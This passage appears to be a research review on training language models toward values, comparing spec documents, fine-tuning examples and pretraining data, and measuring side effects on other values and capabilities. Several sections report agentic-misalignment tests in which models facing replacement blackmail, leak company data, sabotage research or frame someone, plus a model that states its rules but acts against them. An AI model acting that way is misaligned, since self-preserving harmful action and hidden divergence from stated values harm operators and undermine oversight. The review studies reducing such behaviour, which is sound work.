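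$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

$T$ is the model's score for the value under each kind of training. Suppose a model scores 0.40 with neither, 0.60 with the documents alone and 0.45 with the chats alone. If the effects add up, the model with both will score 0.65 and $I$ will be zero. If it scores 0.80, $I$ is 0.15, and the documents have changed what the model learns from the chats.

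The table gives $I$ for each model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Affordability | American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 [−0.083, 0.003] | 0.160 [0.110, 0.210] |
| Gemma | 0.115 [0.069, 0.162] | 0.043 [0.004, 0.081] |
| OLMo | −0.008 [−0.056, 0.039] | 0.092 [0.049, 0.136] |
| Qwen | −0.025 [−0.068, 0.018] | 0.020 [−0.029, 0.069] |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 [0.139, 0.260] | 0.010 [−0.032, 0.052] |
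| Granite | 0.084 [0.039, 0.129] | 0.062 [0.019, 0.106] |

Baines and colleagues find strong evidence that the documents shift views by themselves, but only weak evidence that they change how fine-tuning generalises. Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero and none lies below it, so the effect on generalisation probably exists in some models, but it is small on average and hard to predict. Mistral Nemo had the largest effect for affordability but almost none for American values, and Llama showed the reverse.

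A positive $I$ does not always mean that the chats brought out the value. In OLMo, the model with both kinds of training was less pro-American than the one with documents alone. $I$ was still positive because the documents limited the loss from the cheese chats, which lowered the score by more than 0.09 without them. $I$ can also understate a combined effect when the documents alone push a score close to its maximum, because the chats then have little room to raise it.

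The replication by Baines and colleagues was only approximate, because Li and colleagues had not released all their data and scoring code. It also used one random seed instead of four, so its confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### Fewer examples, but 41 million tokens of documents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. The spec explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single-turn conversations with no email or tools.

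The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the model misbehaved. The fine-tuning examples here included written reasoning. The last two columns give results from Baines and colleagues, who retested the same released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5, retested | Qwen3, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68 | 54 | 67 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning only | 48 | 14 | 48 | 14 |
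| Documents and fine-tuning | 5 | 7 | 3 | 11 |

The retest confirmed the large overall drop. When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 themselves, they got 6% with the documents and 44% without them. For Qwen3, however, fine-tuning produced most of the drop, and the documents accounted for only the last three percentage points in the retest.

Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer with the weaker examples, which had no written reasoning, but only 10 times fewer with examples that included it. With enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment without any documents. Each point in the comparison comes from a single training run.

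These ratios exclude the 41 million tokens of documents. At the largest size tested, a 40-fold saving reduces 80,000 examples to 2,000. The 78,000 examples saved would have to average about 525 tokens each to equal the documents. If they are shorter, the developer has trained on more text overall. The balance is worse at smaller sizes. A developer who goes from 10,000 examples to 250, at 500 tokens each, saves about 5 million tokens and adds 41 million.

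The method could still be worth using, because good examples may cost more per token to produce than documents, and one set of documents can cover a whole spec. In the low-data runs, adding the documents also led to better behaviour than the same fine-tuning alone. The evidence shows that the method reduces the number of examples needed, but nobody has shown that it reduces the total amount of training text.

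### Putting the reasons into the examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction in the data needed that doesn't depend on a separate set of documents. The Anthropic researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on three tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Researchers first generated scenarios very similar to the tests and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses (30 million tokens) in which it did nothing wrong. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as one telling the model to think carefully about its role and act openly, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the model was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.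 Increasing the data to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

A dataset of only 3 million tokens did equally well, which is the basis for the claimed 28-fold saving. It consists of conversations in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with Anthropic's constitution. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour than the models trained on near-copies, so it hadn't just learned the three tests.

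The choice of subject alone doesn't explain why less data was needed. To make the advice data, Claude drafted and revised each prompt, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that last rewrite, misbehaviour after training was 19%, barely below the starting point and worse than the 15% from the plain near-copies. Leaving out the revision of the prompts raised misbehaviour only to 2%. The 85-million-token and 3-million-token datasets therefore differ in the care taken over the answers as well as in subject, and a fairer test would have rewritten the near-copies in the same way. The 3 million figure also excludes the drafts that Claude generated and replaced.

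Rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways besides adding reasons. The drop from 15% to 3% is better evidence that reasons help, since both sets of answers avoided the harmful action in the same kind of scenario. The researchers got similar results when they cut several of the datasets to 8,000 conversations each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

### When a few clear examples do the same job

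The most informative test of documents against examples uses a shipping business that Baines and colleagues invented. A model assigns crews to trading runs. It can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, whose rules cover things like a crew's skill and how recently it last worked.

The researchers trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments. In the basic version, the charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew, so the examples, like the cheese chats, were ambiguous: the dispatcher could have been following the charter or choosing on price. In another version, the dispatcher picked the charter's crew over a cheaper one in 164 of the examples (2%). The control models had extra training on ordinary text instead of the documents.

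The table gives the percentage of new cases in which the model followed the charter even though doing so cost more. The token counts include four passes over the documents.

| Model | Document tokens | Neither | Documents only | 164 clear examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 22 | 65 | 65 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 43 | 75 | 85 | 91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 37 | 90 | 77 | 92 |

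In the two Gemma models, 164 clear examples did at least as well as the documents, which contained hundreds of times as much text. Differences of ten points may not mean much, because each figure comes from one training run and the 27-billion-parameter control varied between 26% and 43% as the amount of ordinary text changed. Still, a developer who can write clear examples should probably start with those. Documents are more useful when the developer can't anticipate or stage the cases that matter.

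Clear examples can also undo the effect of the documents. When the 164 examples favoured the cheapest crew, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 13% of cases instead of 90%, and increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised this to 17%. This is less surprising in the Bayesian picture. If each such example doubles the odds in favour of profit, ten of them overcome starting odds of a thousand to one against it, and the thousands of ambiguous examples don't shift the odds back.

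In conversation, the model still described the charter accurately and endorsed following rules over making profit about as often as before. A developer who checked only its stated values would have missed the change in its behaviour.

Documents offered more protection in the email test. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31% of runs with the documents and 65% without them. When they reversed 20%, the model with documents misbehaved at the original rate of 67%. Conflicting examples are a realistic risk because public preference datasets contain many pairs both for and against a trait such as honesty.

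### Adding the documents earlier

Developers can also mix such documents into the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations and why those systems reject the alternative. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

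The added text reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9% on questions for which the researchers had generated documents. They had generated an average of about 2,800 per question, so the training closely resembled the test. But the share also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had generated no documents. After both models received the same SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time and the model trained on the added text did so 9% of the time.

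Adding documents only at the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. A model that received 500 million synthetic tokens at that stage chose badly in 15.2% of cases after SFT and DPO, compared with 13.2% for a model that received eleven times as many. The late addition used far fewer documents, but 500 million tokens is still far more than a typical fine-tuning dataset.

Tice and colleagues report that the models lost some general ability. The average score across seven benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the documents were included throughout training, and to 0.47 when they were added late.

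| Benchmark | No added documents | Added throughout | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Scores on two tests fell by 11 points each, which the average doesn't show. The researchers describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged, but these fell by 6 points in the models that received the documents late. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too many for the researchers to repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

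Whether the benefit survives the training that companies now use is less clear. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. A small advantage remained on the original multiple-choice questions. On more realistic chat and software tasks, however, a model trained on stories about badly behaved AI systems scored about the same as one trained on stories about well-behaved ones. The three models, including one trained without added documents, didn't differ significantly in general ability.

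Kutasov and colleagues report the opposite for a smaller Claude model: the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Later training that rewards the same values probably helps preserve them. In Baines and colleagues' shipping task, where reinforcement learning rewarded choices that fitted either motive, the documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the researchers let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

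Google DeepMind got useful results from training Gemini 3 Flash on documents, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which severely damaged the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning on conversations improved scores on all four of the team's behaviour tests, and adding documents improved most of them. The early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

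### Broad principles or narrow behaviours?

The case for teaching principles is strongest where narrow training has failed. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike the training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. The two models differ in other ways too, but the advice experiment supports the same conclusion.

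Li and colleagues expanded a five-rule spec into two versions of equal length, one explaining the values behind each rule and the other adding more specific rules. Both versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with the explanations and to 12% with the added rules. In Qwen3, the two versions differed only slightly, at 0% and 2%. Explanations therefore seem to help most with rules that a model might reinterpret.

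Baines and colleagues are more pessimistic about generalisation. They described all seven rules of the charter in the documents but included only five in fine-tuning. On cases that depended on the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success from 19% to 53%, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's from 26% to 37%. Removing worked cases of those two rules from the documents made the gains smaller. In a second experiment, which used an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on four of its rules reduced GLM-4.5-Air's use of four others from 75% to 50%.

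These tests are better evidence about learning rules from descriptions than about learning from reasons. Knowing that a crew must have the right skill doesn't help a model infer that ties should go to the crew with more past deferrals, and no principle connects the Python rules. In the document generator's instructions, the dispatcher even follows a rule because its objective is to apply the charter exactly. A spec that explains why blackmail is wrong gives a model much more to reason from in an unfamiliar case.

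Models can also learn broad aims without training on documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that OpenAI improved dozens of measures of good behaviour by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training. Varied examples may therefore provide some of the benefit that Li and colleagues get from explanations.

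Training on a principle also needs to cover when the principle doesn't apply. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example looked reasonable, but almost all of them called for a question, so the model learned to ask one every time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". The team's most successful description of the target traits explained when not to apply them and how to weigh them against each other, but the team didn't test how much that explanation contributed.

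## What happens to the values that were not trained?

Training a model toward one value usually changes others as well. When Liu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3 8B toward single values, the other values shifted on average more than half as far as the target value. None of the studies discussed here compares this approach with general preference training at the same gain on the target value, so it is unclear whether general preference training disturbs other values less.

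*Value Alignment Tax* gives an example of an off-target shift. The researchers asked a model what it would do at a crowded health fair, and it said it would guide families to services and watch their children. When the prompt also included four examples of decisions that suppress power, the model said it would stand back and let families manage alone. The new answer involves less power, but it also gives families less help. The researchers picked cases with large changes, so this one isn't typical.

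### Measuring shifts relative to the gain

The researchers tested four models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 4B. They generated 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene, they generated actions that express or suppress each of 56 narrow values, such as wealth or politeness, which are grouped under Schwartz's ten broader values. They kept 9,002 of the resulting 29,568 actions for testing.

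A model rates each action on a five-point scale. The researchers convert the rating to a score from −1 to 1, and reverse its sign if the action goes against the value. Averaging over the narrow values gives a score for each Schwartz value. The change in the score for value $w$ on test item $s$ from before to after training is $\delta_s(w)$.

The on-target gain is the average of these changes for the target value $v$. Gain-normalised deviation divides the average change in another value by the size of that gain:

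$$\tilde{\delta}_v(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[\delta_s(w)]}{|\text{Gain}(v)|}$$

A result of 0.5 means the other value rose half as far as the target moved. This puts strong and weak training on the same scale, but it becomes unreliable when the gain is small. If the target moved by only 0.01, a change of 0.02 in another value would give a deviation of 2, even though a change that small could easily be noise.

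An average can also hide changes. If a value rises in half the scenes and falls by the same amount in the other half, its average change is zero. The researchers therefore also check whether two values tend to shift together from one item to the next. For each pair of values $u$ and $w$, they calculate the rank correlation $R_{uw}$ between the two lists of changes. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the changes, not their size. The normalised Value Alignment Tax (nVAT) combines all these correlations into one number:

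$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{V}|}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{u,w} R_{uw}^2}$$

Here $\lVert R \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of values.

Suppose a developer trains a model toward security and tests three values in four scenes. The changes in this table are invented.

| Value | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Average |
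|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (target) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Conformity | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Stimulation | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The gain is 0.25, so the gain-normalised deviation is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 for conformity and −0.2 for stimulation. The rank correlations are 0.8 between security and conformity, −0.4 between security and stimulation, and −0.2 between conformity and stimulation. Each correlation appears twice in the matrix, so their squares add up to 2 × (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 1.68. Dividing by 3, the number of values, and taking the square root gives an nVAT of about 0.75.

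This calculation leaves out the diagonal of the matrix, where each value has a correlation of 1 with itself. The published formula doesn't explicitly exclude the diagonal, but the published results make sense only if the researchers did. With the diagonal included, nVAT can never be less than 1 (it would be 1.25 in the example), and the reported figures are all between about 0.09 and 0.16. The paper's heatmaps of the correlations also omit the diagonal.

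The two measures can give different results. If conformity rose by the same 0.15 in every scene, its gain-normalised deviation would still be 0.6. But because these changes would all be equal, they couldn't be ranked and compared with the changes in security, so they would add nothing to nVAT. nVAT therefore doesn't detect a side effect that is the same in every scene. The results tables list gains and nVAT but no gain-normalised deviations, so they don't show how far the other values moved on average.

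### Is nVAT measuring a cost of training?

The reported correlations are very small. With ten values and the diagonal excluded, nVAT is three times the root-mean-square correlation, so an nVAT of 0.12 means the correlations have a typical size of 0.04.

Chance alone produces some correlation between unrelated lists, and the correlation is larger when the lists are shorter. If every correlation used all 9,002 test items, chance would produce an nVAT of about 0.03. With about 600 items, it would produce 0.12, which is as high as many of the reported results. The paper doesn't report the nVAT expected by chance.

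The nVAT figures also barely depend on how much the target value moved. Gemini had a gain of 0.83 and an nVAT of 0.13 when its prompt included eight examples of decisions that suppress hedonism. GPT-4o mini had a gain of only 0.09 with eight examples that favour security, but its nVAT was similar, at 0.14. All 48 combinations of model, value and number of examples in the main prompting results have an nVAT between 0.09 and 0.15.

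The researchers conclude that interventions with similar gains can have very different effects on other values. But a number that barely changes when the gain grows ninefold looks more like a background level than a side effect of changing the target. Calculating nVAT for a baseline-tuned control would show how much of that number is background.

### SFT and DPO in Qwen3 4B

The researchers trained only Qwen3 4B. They used adapters and saved six checkpoints during SFT and six during DPO. The table gives results for training the model to suppress the value "power".

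| Training step | SFT gain | SFT nVAT | DPO gain | DPO nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.081 | 0.124 | −0.005 | 0.122 |
| 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| 160 | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.141 |
| 240 | −0.028 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.134 |
| 348 | −0.008 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.158 |

The researchers write that SFT achieved a higher gain than DPO with a modest increase in nVAT. Their figures contradict the claim about gain, since DPO gained more at every step and SFT never gained more than 0.029. The figures do support their view that DPO had the higher nVAT, except at the first step.

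The sign of the gain is also uncertain. The paper defines gain as the score after training minus the score before, but doesn't specify whether a drop counts as positive when the aim is to suppress a value. If a drop doesn't count as positive, DPO made the model rate power more highly. But the researchers mark the copies with high gain and low nVAT as the most efficient, so they probably reversed the sign for suppressed values.

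DPO's nVAT was already 0.122 at step 40, when power had hardly changed. By step 120, the gain in power had risen to 0.120, but nVAT had risen only to 0.126. In DPO runs with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, the average gain was only about 0.015 at each setting, yet nVAT averaged between 0.127 and 0.135. Both results suggest that most of the nVAT is background, present even when the target value barely changes.

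SFT did much better than DPO for only one of the four targets, stimulation, where its average gain was 0.253 compared with 0.081 for DPO, although the two methods had almost the same nVAT. Both methods lowered security by more than 0.1 when the aim was to raise it. These results come from one small model, so they don't support a general ranking of SFT and DPO.

Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, most often had strong correlations with other values. However, strong correlations also often linked values far apart on the circle. Because the correlations are so weak overall, these results are weak evidence that a model's values are organised like a person's.

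### Training toward 49 values and testing 66

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured how far each value moved. They tested models in scenarios where two values call for different actions. After filtering, they had 11,188 scenarios, or about 340 for each of their 66 values. A language model, Qwen3.6 27B, wrote the scenarios and judged which value each response favoured.

A model's score for a value is its average over all the scenarios involving that value, from 0 to 1. Let $a$ be the score for value $v_2$ before training and $a'$ the score after training toward value $v_1$. The generalisation score is

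$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

The score divides a rise by the remaining gap to 1 and a fall by the starting value. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore scores 0.25 and a fall from 0.6 to 0.45 scores −0.25, even though the rise is 0.1 and the fall is 0.15.

An earlier version of the score used the first formula for falls too. A fall from 0.9 to 0.28 would then score −6.2, and a few results like that could dominate an average. The new version gives the same fall a score of about −0.69.

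The researchers trained models toward 49 of the 66 values and tested each resulting model on all 66, producing a matrix of 3,234 scores. They did this with both DPO and SFT on four models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3 32B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B-A3B), for eight matrices in total. The average on-target score ranged from 0.26 to 0.42 across the matrices, and the average off-target shift was smaller than the average on-target score in all eight.

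The paper gives detailed figures for DPO on Qwen3 8B.

| Measure | Trained value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Average generalisation score | 0.33 | 0.18, ignoring sign |
| Average change in the original score | 0.17 | 0.10, ignoring sign |
| Lowest generalisation score | Not reported separately | −0.79 |

The second column ignores the direction of the shifts, so some of the 0.10 is noise that would appear even if training had no effect on the other values. With about 340 scenarios per value, noise probably accounts for only 0.02 or 0.03 of it. The lowest score means that training toward one value removed 79% of the model's support for another.

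The test measures priorities between values. Each scenario forces a choice, so one of the 66 values can gain only if others lose. This constraint alone doesn't explain the size of the shifts. If the trained value gained 17 points and the other 65 shared the matching loss evenly, each would lose only about a quarter of a point.

The pattern of side effects was similar across models. The rank correlation between matrices was 0.89 to 0.93 when both came from DPO, and 0.87 to 0.94 when both came from SFT. A developer might therefore use a 7-billion-parameter model to predict which values would shift in a 32-billion-parameter one.

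Comparing a DPO matrix with an SFT matrix gave only 0.58 to 0.69, even when both came from the same base model. The algorithm may not be the reason, since DPO used filtered preference pairs and started after a round of value-neutral SFT, while SFT used synthetic conversations and started from the base model.

Some of the similarity might have little to do with relationships between values. If DPO lowers support for one value regardless of the target, that value's score will fall in every DPO matrix. Researchers could estimate this general effect by averaging the value's scores over all the models trained toward other values. Subtracting that average would leave the part that depends on the target.

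### Predicting which values will shift

Comparing the written descriptions of values hardly helps a developer avoid side effects, because the similarity of two descriptions barely predicts whether the values will move together. Liu and colleagues converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. The rank correlation between this similarity and the generalisation scores was only 0.05.

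Comparing the model's internal activations worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45. In one version, the base model writes responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. The difference between the average activations for the two groups gives a direction for the value, called a persona vector. If the directions for two values are close, the prediction is that training toward one will raise the other.

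No measure of similarity could predict the scores perfectly, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training may not be. For example, training for honesty might affect tact more than training for tact affects honesty. This limited the best possible correlation to about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 explains about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so similarity can help a developer decide which values to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

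The method doesn't need the training data, so a developer could get a rough forecast of the shifts before collecting any preference pairs. Persona vectors made from the DPO pairs predicted the shifts only slightly better than those made from generic responses, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers also used persona vectors to sort 266 values seen in conversations with Claude into four groups, which roughly cover emotional support, rigour, care for society and integrity. They then tested whether values in the same group had similar side effects. The grouping did 2.61 standard deviations better than random groupings, compared with 1.62 for LitmusValues, a set of categories based on theories of human values. Theories of human values therefore help predict which values will have similar side effects, though less well than the model's activations do.

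Similarity may also matter when a developer trains several values at once. The researchers trained 64 copies of Qwen3 8B, each toward a different set of six values. They then inserted a reply that went against those values into a conversation and checked whether the model kept going against them. Models trained on values with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions of the values had no significant effect.

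### Related values and default values

In open-ended writing, several values can become more common together. Arora and colleagues listed the most common values in their models' responses about political topics after both training and a system prompt. The table shows some of the results for models that had already been post-trained.

| Target value | Most common values in the responses |
|---|---|
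| Creativity | Creativity, innovation, inclusivity, empathy, understanding |
| Honesty | Honesty, respect, transparency, fairness, accuracy |
| Justice | Justice, fairness, accountability, equality, transparency |
| Curiosity | Curiosity, understanding, empathy, inclusivity, innovation |
| Deception | Transparency, accountability, understanding, respect, justice |

Creativity came with innovation, and justice came with fairness. Some of these pairs are close to synonyms, so the labelling model may have given two names to the same feature of a response. The result for deception is more surprising, because the most common value in that case was its opposite, transparency. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier safety training.

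The lists don't show which values rose, because they give the most common values after training, not the changes. The value "understanding" is among the top five for 11 of the 15 target values, including deception and violence. These models probably express it on political topics anyway. Subtracting the original model's frequencies would separate such defaults from side effects of the training.

The researchers also counted how many different values each model expressed. A system prompt reduced this number in all the models, while training alone left it close to the original level in post-trained models. A prompt also produced a larger gain in the target values in post-trained models, but a developer who uses one for that reason may have to accept a narrower range of other values.

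### Validation and human-like language

Arora and colleagues tested human-like language with AnthroBench, a benchmark of 14 behaviours. Some are claims about the model itself, such as having emotions, childhood memories or a body. Others build a relationship with the user, such as validation, which means affirming the user's opinions, feelings and experiences as legitimate. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge whether each response showed the behaviour.

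Compared with the original models, the models showed more empathy and more validation for every target value. Other effects depended on the target:

- In Mistral's instruct model, training toward open-mindedness produced the largest increases in empathy and expressions of emotion.
- The same model claimed more often to have a physical form after training toward humour.
- Across all eight models, training toward empathy also increased claims of sentience and emotion.

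Unlike the other human-like behaviours, expressions of desire became less common for every target value, although the original models had expressed desires often. The researchers' summary that all values increase human-like language therefore holds overall but not for every behaviour.

They also describe the models as more sycophantic, which goes a little beyond what the benchmark measures. Telling a user that it's reasonable to feel hurt is validation, but it isn't agreement with a false claim. The concern is still reasonable, and the researchers cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training for warmth also increased factual errors.

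Training may not have caused all of this. The published results come from models that were also instructed, in a system prompt, to express the value. An instruction to be empathetic could easily produce more empathetic language without any training. Testing the trained models without the prompt, and the original models with it, would separate the two effects.

### Refusals and harmful behaviour

Value training can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests. The same researchers gave their models 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark, on subjects such as cybercrime and discrimination. They again used both training and a system prompt, and averaged the results over all eight models.

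Models refused harmful instructions more often after training toward most of the values that people usually call positive, including empathy, honesty and legality, and after training toward privacy. As expected, they refused less often after training toward deception or violence. Training toward creativity reduced refusals the most. A model trained this way might treat a harmful instruction as a writing exercise, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

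More refusals do not necessarily make a model better. All 500 instructions were harmful, so the test can't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests. Some of the increase could also come from the three base models in the average learning to refuse at all from the preference pairs, especially since one source dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, is about safety.

Training a model toward a value that sounds good can also make it less safe. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train models toward Schwartz's values, such as benevolence and achievement, and examined the effect on safety. *Value Alignment Tax* cites their work as evidence that value training can amplify harmful behaviour. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the higher refusal rates for honesty and legality, because the two studies used different values, data and training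 methods. Valuing achievement, for example, gives a model no obvious reason to refuse a harmful request.

### Does general preference training shift other values less?

General preference training probably shifts stances on contested topics less, in absolute terms, than training toward chosen values does. Most of these stances barely moved when Bhatia and colleagues trained small models on ordinary preference pairs. But general training also produces little gain in any particular value, so a small total shift doesn't mean that it is more precise.

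Suppose general training raises honesty by 2 points and shifts other values by an average of 1 point, while targeted training raises honesty by 20 points and shifts the others by an average of 4. General training shifts the other values less overall, but it shifts them by half a point for each point of honesty gained, compared with a fifth of a point for targeted training. These numbers are invented, and real ones could favour either approach.

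The increase in validation may be a side effect that both approaches share. It appeared for every target, so its cause may be something common to all the training runs, such as the preference datasets. Arora and colleagues suggest that the values in these datasets also affect models when the datasets are used for ordinary post-training. This is less certain for empathy, because the original judges rejected the more empathetic response slightly more often than they chose it.

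Dividing by the gain is an imperfect way to compare the approaches because it assumes that side effects grow in proportion to the gain. A better method would be to save copies of both models during training and compare two in which the target value has risen equally. The SFT and DPO results for power in Qwen3 4B can't be compared this way because no SFT copy came close to DPO's gain.

A developer could use the 66-value test to compare the side effects of targeted and general training when both raise the chosen value by the same amount. For example, if training on randomly drawn preference pairs raised honesty by 5 points, the developer could find the copy of the honesty-trained model that had also gained 5 points and compare how the other 65 values shifted in each model. This comparison wouldn't be possible for honesty if general training didn't raise it at all.

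## Does value training weaken reasoning and knowledge?

Training a model toward one value seems to lower its scores on standard tests only slightly. In the two studies that trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters toward ten or more values, average scores for academic knowledge and school mathematics fell by no more than about three points. But a model can keep those scores and still give worse answers in conversation. When researchers trained five models to sound warm, the models gave more wrong answers to factual and medical questions, although most did as well as before on the standard tests. General preference training can also lower scores, in one Qwen model's case by almost ten points in mathematics.

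### Early findings on the alignment tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model might lose through alignment. They found that modest interventions such as prompting did not harm the performance of large models. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that InstructGPT did worse on several public tests of question answering and translation after reinforcement learning, and they reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text into the training. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, also found that RLHF made models lose some of what they had learned in pretraining.

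PALMS had pointed the other way, since GPT-3's capability scores barely changed, but such short training had little opportunity to disturb anything else.

### Scores after training toward one value

Nie and colleagues tested the models they had trained to rate one of Schwartz's values as unimportant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU (academic knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) for each original model and the average for its ten value-trained versions.

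| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, value-trained | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, value-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.10 | 65.85 | 80.44 | 80.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.44 | 67.12 | 77.79 | 75.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98 | 71.56 | 88.55 | 87.22 |

All six averages fell, by between 0.18 and 2.25 points, so a small loss is more likely than none. But the values may not be the cause, because the researchers compared these models with the originals and not with the baseline-tuned control. Up to ten passes over survey questions might lower the scores whatever ratings the data contains. The losses also didn't match the size of the value shift. Falcon3's values moved least, both in the survey and in the Reddit judgements, but it lost the most on MMLU.

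An average over ten models can hide one bad result. If nine of the Falcon3 versions had kept their MMLU scores, the tenth would have had to lose 22.5 points to produce this average. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a developer would release only one of the ten models, and its loss could be larger than the average.

The survey data trains the models to answer with a single digit, but they seem to have learned to do this only when someone asks for a rating. If they had answered the GSM8K word problems the same way, they would have skipped the working and often been wrong, yet their scores barely moved. The researchers marked a response correct if its final number was right, even if it didn't follow the expected format.

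Arora and colleagues tested their eight models on the same two benchmarks and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The table shows the average change, in points, across the 15 target values.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −1 | −1 | −5.63 |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | −1 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, base | −3 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | −2 | 0 | −1.05 |
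| OLMo 2 13B, SFT | 0 | 0 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | +5 | 0 | +4.21 |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruct | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, instruct | 0 | −1 | +3.11 |

The paper doesn't state its units, and the first two columns assume that a listed change of 0.01 means one percentage point. It is hard to believe that the listed changes are already in percentage points, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, each worth about 0.08 points, and a change of 0.05 points would be less than one answer. On the more plausible reading, the description of GSM8K as "virtually unaffected" is too strong for the Llama instruct model, which improved by 5 points, and for the Mistral base model, which lost 3.

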